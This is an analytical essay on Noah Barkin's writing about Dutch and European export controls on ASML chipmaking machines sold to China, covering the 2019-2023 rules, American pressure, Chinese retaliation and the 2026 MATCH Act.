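# Noah Barkin on Dutch and European semiconductor export controls toward China

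## Who is Noah Barkin, and which chip controls was he writing about?

Noah Barkin is an American analyst and former Reuters journalist who works from Berlin and writes about Europe's relations with China. Since 2020 he has regularly written about export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send certain products or technologies abroad. Governments have long applied these rules to dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. In recent years the United States has used them to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make chips, out of China, and it has pressed its allies to do the same. The Netherlands mattered more than most of those allies because the Dutch company ASML builds machines that every leading chipmaker needs. Barkin has written about how European governments responded to the pressure and whether the EU or its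 member states should decide on export controls.

### Barkin's work and his sources

Barkin spent 25 years as a reporter and editor in European capitals and New York before turning to policy analysis, according to the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank focused on transatlantic relations. At Reuters he was a bureau chief, a regional editor and a roving Europe correspondent. From September 2019 to January 2020 he was a fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. The paper he wrote there is his first long work on export controls.

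*Export Controls and the US-China Tech War* came out on 18 March 2020, two and a half years before the American chip rules that made the subject prominent. It responded to a minor US Commerce Department proposal, made that January, to control software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery. Barkin saw the proposal as the start of a campaign. He expected Washington to begin with artificial intelligence, quantum computing and 3D printing, and to turn later to "foundational" technologies such as chipmaking equipment. Controls on that equipment did follow. The MERICS paper already used ASML as its case study and called the company's troubles "a flashing-red alarm for European countries". Barkin conceded that ASML was an unusual case, because very few emerging technologies take the form of one large, expensive machine on which China's industrial plans depend.

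Most of his writing since then has gone into a monthly newsletter, *Watching China in Europe*. The German Marshall Fund published it for years, and its site carries an issue as late as January 2026. By May 2026 Barkin was publishing under the same title on Substack, partly for paying subscribers. He is also a senior advisor in the China practice at Rhodium Group, a research firm that advises governments and companies. ChinaFile lists him under his earlier title in that practice, managing editor. Rhodium Group still lists him as a visiting senior fellow in the German Marshall Fund's Indo-Pacific Program. He remains a regular commentator, and in October 2026 he appeared in Euronews' *Europeans ‘far more united’ on China after Berlin pivot* (2026).

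In June 2023, as the Dutch government was finishing its new chip rules, Barkin testified twice in Washington. His 7 June statement to a Senate subcommittee on Europe, *Aligning Transatlantic Approaches to China* (2023), does not mention ASML or chips. Eight days later he appeared before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China. In that longer testimony, *Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023), he gave the Dutch controls one sentence, citing them as a sign that the Netherlands had "leaned more closely toward Washington" than France. Both texts are mainly about Germany, France, the European Commission and how American officials should talk to them. Chip controls are one part of Barkin's work on Europe and China, and he writes about them as someone who studies governments, not as a semiconductor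 specialist.

His evidence comes mostly from conversations. For the 2020 paper he spoke with officials in member states and EU institutions, some of whom asked for anonymity because they had no authority to speak publicly. Quotations in the paper carry labels such as "senior official from a Benelux country". According to the MERICS press release, he also spoke with senior US officials. An endnote dates the talks to a "five-month period between November and January", which cannot be right; they seem more likely to have spanned the five months of his fellowship. His German Marshall Fund newsletter, *Watching China in Europe* (2026), also draws on unnamed officials. In the January 2026 issue, a senior German official sums up Berlin's China policy as sceptical waiting. In the May 2026 issue, two EU officials tell Barkin that the Commission will ask European leaders in June for a mandate to take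 tougher trade measures against China.

Reporting of this kind can reveal a plan weeks before anyone announces it, and readers can then check it. The May 2026 issue gave the date of the European Council, 18 and 19 June, so anyone could see afterwards whether the Commission had asked. Such reporting can also record doubts about American policy that a minister would never voice at a press conference. It shows much less about how many people share a view, because readers cannot tell how many officials Barkin asked, who declined to talk, or whether the one he quotes speaks for a government or for one side of an argument inside a ministry. Officials who brief journalists also usually want something. When one of them tells Barkin that Europe may "have no choice" but a trade conflict with China, the official may be predicting a conflict or preparing member states for it.

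Conversations in Brussels or Berlin cannot establish whether an export control slows Chinese chipmaking. That requires evidence such as machine shipments, factory output and chips that engineers have taken apart. Barkin does use harder evidence where he has it. His 2023 testimony draws on Rhodium's investment data, including the finding that German firms made 84 per cent of EU direct investment in China in 2022. On the American pressure over ASML, the 2020 paper cites a Reuters investigation from that January as well as his interviews, although Reuters also relied on unnamed sources. Rhodium's clients are another reason for some care, since some have a stake in the policies he writes about. Nothing in his published work on chips points to a client's influence, but a reader cannot rule it out.

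### What the machines do

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The chipmaker first coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film. The machine then shines light onto a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a shrunken image of that pattern onto the film. The light changes the film's chemistry, so a developer fluid dissolves some parts and leaves others. Other machines etch away the uncovered material or deposit new material on it, and the process repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

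The smallest feature that such a machine can print in one exposure follows a simple rule:

R = k × λ / NA

Here R is the size of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the process and in practice cannot fall below about 0.25. Engineers can print smaller features by shortening the wavelength or raising the numerical aperture.

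The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV, the most capable kind, puts a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Water bends light more than air does, which raises the aperture from a little over 0.9 to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines instead shorten the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres, and their standard aperture is 0.33. With k at 0.3, the rule gives about 43 nanometres for immersion DUV and about 12 for EUV. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. A laser produces the light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma. The machines Barkin described in 2020 weighed 180 tons and cost about 150 million dollars each.

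ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Its big customers are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. In immersion DUV it has one established competitor, Nikon of Japan, which sells far fewer machines. Chinese firms have been trying for years to build their own immersion machines, but in October 2026 Chiu, in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, judged the newest not yet ready for production. A government that can stop ASML's sales can therefore hold back a chip industry in a way few other export controls allow.

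Immersion DUV is the older technology, but it can print patterns finer than 43 nanometres if a chipmaker splits a dense layer across two or more masks and prints them one after another, each in the gaps left by the last. Every extra exposure takes time and ruins some chips, but TSMC used this method, without EUV, for the first generation of its 7-nanometre process. (The "7" is a trade name, not the size of any feature on the chip.) By 2022 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was also making chips of roughly this class without EUV.

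Developers train large AI models on thousands of processors working together, and a processor performs better for the power it draws when its maker can fit more transistors onto it. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for this work when the US introduced its rules, has 54 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it with that same 7-nanometre process. Its successor, the H100, has 80 billion, and TSMC makes it with EUV. A ban on EUV sales alone would therefore have kept China from making the newer chip at home, but left it the main tool for making something like the older one.

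The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, interprets the later agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan as aimed at military uses of AI. It argues that the Chinese state can turn civilian technology to military ends and that no foreign supplier can verify the final use. Even if only 5 per cent of China's AI sector were military, it says, the other 95 per cent could be repurposed. Those percentages are illustrative. The same argument would justify controls on almost any technology useful to AI. Barkin found this reasoning in Washington in 2019, when the State Department official Christopher Ford said that no Chinese promise of peaceful use was reliable if the technology had military value. Many of the Europeans Barkin interviewed suspected that the real aim was to hold back China's technology in general.

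### The rules, from 2019 to 2023

The first restriction on ASML needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In this forum, 42 states, including the United States, Japan, Russia and nearly every EU member, agree by consensus on which dual-use goods to control. Each state applies the lists through its own law and issues its own licences, so ASML needed a Dutch licence when SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to block the sale, and the government has withheld the licence since 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a customer in China.

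For the next three years ASML could go on selling DUV machines there freely. The American rules of 7 October 2022 changed the setting, though at first they changed little for ASML itself. They had three main parts:

- A licence requirement for exports to China of chips above set levels of computing performance and data-transfer speed. Both the A100 and the H100 exceeded them. The requirement also reached chips that foreign factories such as TSMC's made with American technology.
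- A licence requirement for American equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips: logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres and below, and flash memory with 128 layers or more.
- A bar on American citizens, residents and companies helping such factories without a licence, wherever the equipment came from.

The third part affected ASML directly, and the company told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the text. But ASML told investors in October 2022 that the new rules did not change its exports of lithography machines from the Netherlands. Under the de minimis rule, the United States claims control over a foreign-made product when American content exceeds a set share of its value, which was 25 per cent for most sales to China.

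That left a gap in the American policy. US equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research were losing Chinese orders, while Dutch and Japanese firms could still supply the same factories. Chorzempa and von Daniels (2023) point out in *New US Export Controls* that the United States had acted without its allies' explicit consent, and that controls of this kind do not work when one country applies them alone. American officials also argued that Chinese firms could make advanced chips on older DUV machines with the help of other tools, mostly American etching equipment, according to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan. SMIC's chips support that argument.

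In late January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States to restrict exports of their own chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments published the terms, so they are known only from the national rules that followed. On 8 March, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the government would require licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines and for some equipment that deposits material on wafers. The letter named neither China nor ASML. The government published the final regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

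The regulation covered immersion lithography machines that can align one layer over another to within 1.5 nanometres, which in ASML's catalogue meant the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and the models after it, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The slightly less accurate NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i were not covered until later American and Dutch rules added them. The regulation also covered the protective membranes for EUV masks and certain machines for growing or depositing very thin films, a speciality of another Dutch company, ASM International. It applied to exports to every destination outside the EU, including China.

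The regulation required exporters to apply for a licence, which the government would grant or refuse case by case. IEP@BU writes that ASML "could also no longer export" its most advanced DUV machines, and many news reports use similar wording, but when the rule took effect, ASML held licences to keep shipping some of the listed machines to China until the end of 2023. The legal form of a control is a poor guide to how strict it will be in practice. EUV machines are also subject only to a licence requirement, yet none has been delivered to a Chinese buyer.

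## What did Barkin make of the Dutch decision to restrict ASML's sales?

Barkin thought the Dutch had acted reluctantly and under American pressure. He also took their decision as a sign that European governments were starting to treat trade with China as a security matter. The record of the talks supports his account of the pressure well, but his conclusion about Europe much less.

### The order from SMIC

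Barkin's 2020 paper gives SMIC's order for an EUV machine only a short case study, in which the Dutch government, under American pressure, "refused" ASML a licence. But the Reuters investigation he drew on, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, reports that the Dutch government first granted the licence. American officials then looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine under the de minimis rule, but found too little American content to claim control over the sale.

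The Trump administration then turned to lobbying the Dutch, holding at least four rounds of talks. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and shortly after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it.

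"Refused" was a little strong, because the Dutch government had let ASML's licence lapse without publicly rejecting an application, and ASML had applied again and was still waiting in January 2020. Barkin also left out the original approval, which would have helped his case, since a reversal after months of lobbying is better evidence of American pressure than a refusal from the start. The lobbying also came close to a threat. According to CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, a senior US official told Dutch diplomats that good allies did not sell such equipment to China and that Washington could cut off the American parts ASML needed.

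By January 2020 the American and Chinese ambassadors were arguing in the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020) quotes both. The American, Pete Hoekstra, said the technology "does not belong in certain places". Xu Hong, the Chinese ambassador, complained that the Dutch were "politicising our trade relationship under American pressure" and warned that relations would suffer.

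Barkin accepted that few technologies resemble an EUV machine, but he was alarmed by Washington's pressure, which it could also apply to other European companies with technology China wanted. He also expected the Americans to lose patience with the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule and press a small group of allies in Europe and Japan to act outside it. The January 2023 deal was an agreement of this kind.

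### A reluctant partner

In his December 2022 newsletter, Barkin mentioned the chip talks only in a list of European grievances. The others included American subsidies for green industry, which European governments feared would draw factories to the United States while they were buying American gas and fighter jets. He wrote that, with the pressure over chip equipment as well, "the pique is understandable". He worried that the quarrel would distract both sides from China, and did not discuss whether the American request was reasonable.

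Dutch ministers were still resisting in public. Trade minister Schreinemacher said the Netherlands did not want to copy the American measures, and economics minister Micky Adriaansens wanted something substantial in return for any new limits. After Rutte met President Biden on 17 January 2023, he reported only "gradual progress". Ten days later, the negotiators were finishing the deal.

In his next newsletter, Barkin described the Dutch as "reluctant participants" whom the Biden administration had pressed into adopting the US restrictions. He still called the deal an important step towards a common policy on China. Paul van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, was harsher. Drawing on Politico's reporting, he argued in *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion* (2023) that the threat of unilateral American measures had left the Dutch government little choice.

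Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, give the American side in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. They call the October 2022 US rules a gamble that "paid off". The risk was that Dutch or Japanese firms would replace American toolmakers in China. Developing a rival to an established American machine can cost billions. That made little sense while the Americans were competing for the same customers, but the expense might have been justified once they left the Chinese market. Allen and Benson estimate that China would have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Washington therefore wanted its allies to promise that their companies would not fill the gap, and to stop selling China their own advanced lithography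 machines.

Allen and Benson credit the outcome to an administration that took its allies' concerns seriously, including their wish for secrecy, which probably gave Beijing less reason to retaliate. Their account is kinder than van Gerven's, but both could be true, since Washington could threaten the Dutch and still help them keep the result quiet. Allen and Benson were also judging the diplomacy before the Dutch or Japanese had published any rules. By "paid off" they mean that the allies joined. It was not yet clear whether the controls would hold back Chinese chipmaking.

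### Breton's speech and the mood in Europe

On the day the negotiators were finishing, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, gave a speech at CSIS across town. Barkin thought the timing mattered, and argued that Breton's endorsement of the American aim gave the Dutch "the European cover that they had sought". The Netherlands could now present its decision as consistent with European policy, and China would find it harder to single the country out.

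The CSIS transcript, *Transatlantic Tech and Security*, confirms the endorsement. Breton said Europe fully agreed with "the objective of depriving China from the most advanced chips", but added that such measures should go no further than security required and that the United States should pursue them in open partnership with Europe. Barkin's newsletter leaves out those conditions. They matter because many Europeans suspected that Washington was going further than security required, and the deal was secret. Breton also had no authority over Dutch export licences.

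The cover soon looked inadequate. After Schreinemacher announced the new controls in March, the Commission's trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, called for a common European approach. Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, complained in Table.Media's *European politician Lange* (2023) that the Dutch had acted under American pressure and "without consultation with the EU", in a field he said belonged to the EU. According to CEPA's *Netherlands Joins the US Anti-China Tech Chorus*, Schreinemacher insisted it was "a national competence".

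Schreinemacher had the better legal case. Duchâtel's Institut Montaigne analysis, *Europe in the New World of Export Controls* (2023), calls the accusation unfounded because member states issue the licences and may control goods not on the EU's common list. Schreinemacher also told parliament that her government had been in intensive contact with the Commission and other member states to win their support. Lange's political complaint is harder to dismiss, because the EU had no common position when the Dutch made their deal, and Duchâtel warned that a purely national measure would leave them to face Chinese retaliation alone.

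Barkin took the deal and Breton's speech as a sign that European capitals understood the economic security challenge from China "like never before". Neither is good evidence for that. The deal involved only one European government, which had resisted until the last weeks and gave way under pressure, and Breton spoke for no national government. Barkin's own newsletter also included evidence against his conclusion: officials in Brussels worried that neither Germany nor France had grasped the issue, and The Hague had tried and failed to bring Berlin into a joint response.

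Barkin may have been right about where Europe was heading, but the Dutch decision was the wrong example to rely on. He had better evidence in the same issue. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had just toured South America looking for raw materials that Germany could buy from somewhere other than China, and Washington had not forced him to go. An EU official also told Barkin that the China debate was now "all about economic security".

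Barkin was more careful by June, when he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He said it remained to be seen how far Germany and France would limit their economic and technological ties with China, and he described a lasting divide between Europe and the United States over what counted as a security risk. He also made a narrower claim about the Netherlands, saying the chip deal showed that it had leaned closer to Washington than France had.

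That comparison is easier to defend. Rutte wrote in a newspaper that February that the 21st century would be "the century of America", which no French president would have said. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from a Polish state-funded research centre, called the Netherlands the European leader in technological competition with China. In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (January 2025), a later prime minister, Dick Schoof, said both that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the Netherlands and the United States were aligned on China.

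### The Dutch government's own reasons

Dutch ministers explained the decision without reference to American wishes. "We’ve taken this step on national security grounds," Schreinemacher said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). They could point to a policy older than the October 2022 US rules. Schreinemacher had described it in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). On 18 December 2020 the cabinet had adopted three aims for judging exports of chip technology:

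- to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military ones or weapons of mass destruction;
- to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

The date shows that the government had its own security concerns before Biden's officials asked it to restrict DUV machines. Washington may still have influenced those concerns, because the cabinet adopted the policy more than a year after the SMIC affair. The third aim is also partly commercial, which does not fit well with an appeal to security alone.

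The timing in the winter of 2022 is harder for the ministers to explain. On 12 December *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported an agreement to limit exports to China, and two members of parliament asked whether it was true. The ministers' reply of 20 December, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma* (2022), was that no change of policy was at issue and that the Netherlands made its own assessment. Less than six weeks later the government reached its understanding with Washington. In her letter of 8 March 2023, which the Tweede Kamer published under the same title as the earlier one, Schreinemacher cited technological developments and the geopolitical context, and added that talks with international partners had also shown the need for new controls. Most likely, the Dutch had real worries about Chinese chipmaking, and American pressure decided when they acted on them.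 Barkin's description of the Dutch as "reluctant" reflects that pressure but doesn't account for their own worries.

### Too strict or too weak?

Barkin did not say in the 2020 paper, the two newsletters or the June 2023 testimony whether the controls would work. He came closest in 2020, when he wrote that American limits on satellite exports in the 1990s had "backfired spectacularly" because manufacturers moved their operations abroad, but he used the example to explain why officials in Washington disagreed with one another. In February 2023 he wanted Europe to be able to push back against American measures that went too far, but did not say whether these controls did.

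Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, thought the decision would bring no security benefit. He told a Dutch newspaper that chips for military use were already available in China: "That train has left the station." He also complained that American companies had picked up business in China after ASML lost its EUV sale. The Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023) similarly argues that military uses typically involve older chips than the ones these machines help to make. Duchâtel, Allen and Benson reply that militaries use advanced chips in the supercomputers that design weapons, even if the weapons themselves contain older ones. This partly answers Wennink, but chips for those supercomputers would be only a small share of what Chinese factories would make with the machines.

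Many Europeans also feared that the controls would push China to build its own machines, CEPA reported in January 2023. Allen and Benson judged that the DUV machines of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, were then more than fifteen years behind. Chiu thinks even the newest Chinese immersion machines are not yet ready. China was already spending tens of billions of dollars on catching up before the Dutch restricted DUV, so the controls were not the only cause of the effort. But they may have sped it up by giving Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML.

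Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives a more recent example of export controls prompting innovation. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly competitive AI models by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's success shows that good engineers can do more with fewer chips, but making the chips or the machines that produce them is a different problem.

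The feared damage to ASML did not appear at first. CEPA had put the possible loss from a ban on older equipment at up to 1.9 billion dollars. On the day of Schreinemacher's letter, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect. Its sales to China then grew. At the start of 2023, CEPA estimated that they made up about 15 per cent of the total. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, put the share for that year at as much as 25 per cent.

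Critics who think the controls are too weak see those sales as part of the problem. CSDS writes that American officials suspected commercial interests of weakening Dutch resolve, and that Washington then expanded its own controls, bypassing the Dutch government. The sales figure is ambiguous, however, because Chinese chipmakers expected further limits and were buying as much as they could, and the Dutch rules still allowed the sale of many older machines.

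The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives more direct evidence in *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026). It cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were upgrading old ASML machines to produce 7-nanometre chips, and it objects that ASML still sells and services equipment in China. It adds that China works with Russia on battlefield AI, so Dutch machines could indirectly strengthen the Netherlands' most immediate enemy. The point about upgrades and servicing is stronger, because the argument about Russia depends on several further steps, from the machine to the chip to the AI system to its use in Russia.

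SMIC was making chips of roughly the 7-nanometre class before the Dutch rules existed, so such chips do not in themselves show that the rules failed. The volume and cost of production matter more. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that older lithography machines are letting Chinese companies expand output far faster than American policymakers expected, and that SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process. It concedes that the method is inefficient and much more expensive than TSMC's. If the paper is right about the pace, the 2023 rules left China enough equipment to make advanced chips at a high price, and there is a serious case for covering older machines and their maintenance.

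The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the export of all immersion DUV machines to China. Van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised concerns about the bill in Washington in June 2026. Sjoerdsma was one of the two members of parliament who had asked Rutte's government in December 2022 whether limiting Dutch exports was proportionate.

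## What did Barkin warn about pressure from Washington and Beijing, and what followed?

Barkin expected Washington to extend its export rules to European machines without European consent, and he reported Chinese warnings that Beijing might respond by withholding materials Europe needs. Both have since happened. He also advised American officials to consult allies before deciding and to argue in private. The evidence for that advice is more mixed, because the Netherlands has repeatedly tightened its rules after Washington acted alone or threatened to.

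### A threshold of zero

Under the de minimis rule, Washington's claim over a foreign-made product depends on a simple share:

US share = value of controlled US content / price of the finished product × 100

"Controlled" content means parts, software or technology that would need an American licence if shipped separately to the same destination. A Dutch machine that sells for €50 million and contains €5 million of such content has a US share of 10 per cent. If the threshold is 25 per cent, this rule does not cover the machine, and the manufacturer needs only the licences that Dutch law requires. The same machine comes under American law if the threshold is zero, and the manufacturer may then need Washington's permission to sell it to a Chinese factory.

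The 25 per cent US-content threshold had protected ASML when the Commerce Department audited its EUV machine. In his 2020 paper, Barkin warned that Washington might lower the threshold and act alone. The Biden administration did so on 17 October 2023, days before a summit with the EU. In his newsletter the next month, Barkin reported that the new threshold for lithography equipment was zero, which would let Washington claim jurisdiction over a machine "whether or not it includes US content". An EU trade official told him the change was an "unprecedented expansion of the territorial reach of US controls".

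"Whether or not" is wrong, because a machine with no American content has a US share of zero, which does not exceed a threshold of zero. The mistake makes little difference for ASML, whose DUV machines use lasers from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. It would matter for a manufacturer that replaced every American part to escape American law, because the de minimis rule would not cover its machines. To cover them, Washington needs its foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. The October 2022 US rules had already applied that method to advanced chips.

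Barkin's short account also left out two limits on the new rule. The rule covered only immersion machines with an alignment error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, which for ASML meant the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and only when they were going to factories that make advanced chips. It also did not apply to machines on the exporting country's own control list, so the newer models that the Dutch already controlled stayed under Dutch licensing.

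Because of the second limit, the Dutch government had to either put the two older machines on its own export control list or let Washington decide who could buy them. It listed them in September 2024, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited growing security risks. ASML, which now had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences, called the change technical and expected no effect on its financial outlook. The Dutch regained the power to decide on each sale, but they had to adopt the American list to do so.

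Barkin concluded from the October 2023 update that the Biden administration would "continue to play hardball with its European allies", and American pressure did continue. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newer immersion machines, and Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for the shipments to stop. That April, Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, travelled to the Netherlands to discuss the servicing of machines already in China. Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so limiting servicing can reduce the output of factories that bought their equipment before any controls existed.

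Besides applying pressure, Washington let allies keep authority over their own companies if they tightened their export controls. In December 2024, it extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had strict controls of their own.

### Barkin's advice to Washington

In his June 2023 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Barkin recommended that the United States brief and consult European allies before important decisions, such as those on export controls. He warned that open pressure "can backfire" by hardening resistance in some member states, weakening the Europeans who agreed with Washington, and supporting China's portrayal of Europe as an American vassal. He also wanted Washington to offer European companies better access to the American market, so that they had somewhere else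 to sell if they did less business in China.

A week earlier, Barkin (2023) had said in *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Subcommittee on Europe* that American officials should be "active, persistent, patient and when necessary forceful", but behind closed doors.

The transcript of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023) records that a commissioner asked Barkin for an example of pressure that had backfired. He chose the first Trump administration's campaign to keep China's Huawei out of Europe's 5G networks. He thought Washington had been right to raise the issue, but that the campaign had "poisoned" the decision. Europeans, he said, stopped asking whether Huawei was a security risk and began asking whether to "do what Donald Trump tells us".

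The Huawei example is weaker than it sounds. Britain, which Barkin mentioned, first allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G, then banned it in July 2020 after new American sanctions put the company's chip supply in doubt. Germany fits his argument better, since it was still undecided when he wrote his November 2023 newsletter. But the German officials he quoted there blamed the delay on domestic politics and fear of Chinese retaliation, and did not mention resentment of Washington.

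In the same answer, Barkin cited chip controls as an example of good practice, saying the Biden administration "was in Europe before the October 7 export controls were announced". The administration did tell its allies beforehand, but it published the rules without their agreement. Four months after praising this consultation, Barkin described the October 2023 update as "another surprise" for the Europeans.

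The Dutch case supports Barkin's advice about working behind closed doors but counts against his advice about consulting first. Pressure produced the controls, but most of it was private, both over the EUV machine and before the January 2023 deal. If Washington had waited for Dutch agreement in October 2022, it might have waited a long time, because the Dutch had less reason to act before the Americans had accepted losses of their own.

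Acting first also had a drawback for Washington, because a government that joins under pressure may do only as much as it must. American officials soon found the agreement they had obtained through pressure too narrow. They had to go back to the Dutch to ask for controls on the two older machines left out in 2023, and later on servicing. It is impossible to know whether patient consultation would have produced a broader agreement.

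### What Beijing withheld

Barkin told the commission in June 2023 that China had warned EU officials against joining the United States in placing more controls on technology. If Europe did so, Beijing might limit exports of materials and parts that Europe needed for green energy. Europe depended heavily on China for rare earth metals, lithium-ion batteries, solar panels and wind turbines.

China took its first step 18 days later, on 3 July 2023, when its commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. The Dutch had published their rules on chipmaking equipment three days earlier. Manufacturers use the two metals in fibre-optic cables, infrared lenses and some kinds of chip, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. The ministry said the measure targeted no country. In October 2023, three days after the American update, it announced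 controls on graphite, a material used in batteries. The timing suggests retaliation, though Beijing may have prepared the measures earlier and waited for a suitable moment.

Europe's reaction encouraged Barkin. In November 2023 he wrote that fear of Chinese retaliation had not shaped European policy that year as it often had before, and that The Hague was among the capitals willing to use their economic leverage. His assessment was fair for 2023, when China's controls on gallium and germanium raised prices but stopped few factories.

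China's 2025 controls were much more serious. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to every destination, and some European car-parts makers had to halt production lines while they waited for approval. In October, Beijing announced wider controls with its own de minimis rule, under which it claimed authority over certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would examine applications case by case for goods meant for advanced chips or the machines that make them. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year, but the April licence requirements stayed in force.

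Barkin was right about the kind of goods Beijing would hold back, but the cause he described explains only part of what happened. Europe's own chip controls probably contributed to Beijing's gallium controls. In April 2025 a tariff war between the United States and China hurt Europe, and staying out of the American chip controls would not have prevented that.

The dispute that autumn over Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, affected the Netherlands directly. Nexperia makes simple components, such as diodes and transistors, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take power over the company's main decisions because he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Four days later, Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese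 operations from exporting. The company sent about 70 per cent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so carmakers soon warned of shortages.

Court papers showed that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US trade restrictions on its parent company. Karremans denied that he had acted under American pressure. He suspended his order on 19 November, after Beijing had begun to let shipments resume, but the dispute between Nexperia's Dutch management and its Chinese owner continued.

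The Nexperia dispute counts against Barkin's 2023 optimism. The Dutch government was willing to risk retaliation, but it backed down within about seven weeks, when a shortage of very cheap parts threatened Europe's car factories. The dispute was about control of a company, however, so it does not show how China would respond to another limit on ASML.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would replace negotiation over chipmaking equipment with a deadline. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. One of the bill's Senate sponsors, Pete Ricketts, was the senior Republican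 on the subcommittee that heard Barkin recommend quiet persuasion in June 2023.

The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told the Dutch parliament in November that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year. Its third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion, and at that pace a year's business in China would be worth a little over €9 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to 9 billion dollars, which is most of that business. JP Morgan expects a smaller loss and has cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent.

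The Dutch object mainly to Washington deciding for them. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Members of the Dutch parliament also wrote to American lawmakers that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has repeated the older argument that limits on sales would speed up China's own toolmaking. His forecast should be treated with caution because ASML would lose a great deal of money under the bill, but the Dutch objection about authority does not depend on that forecast.

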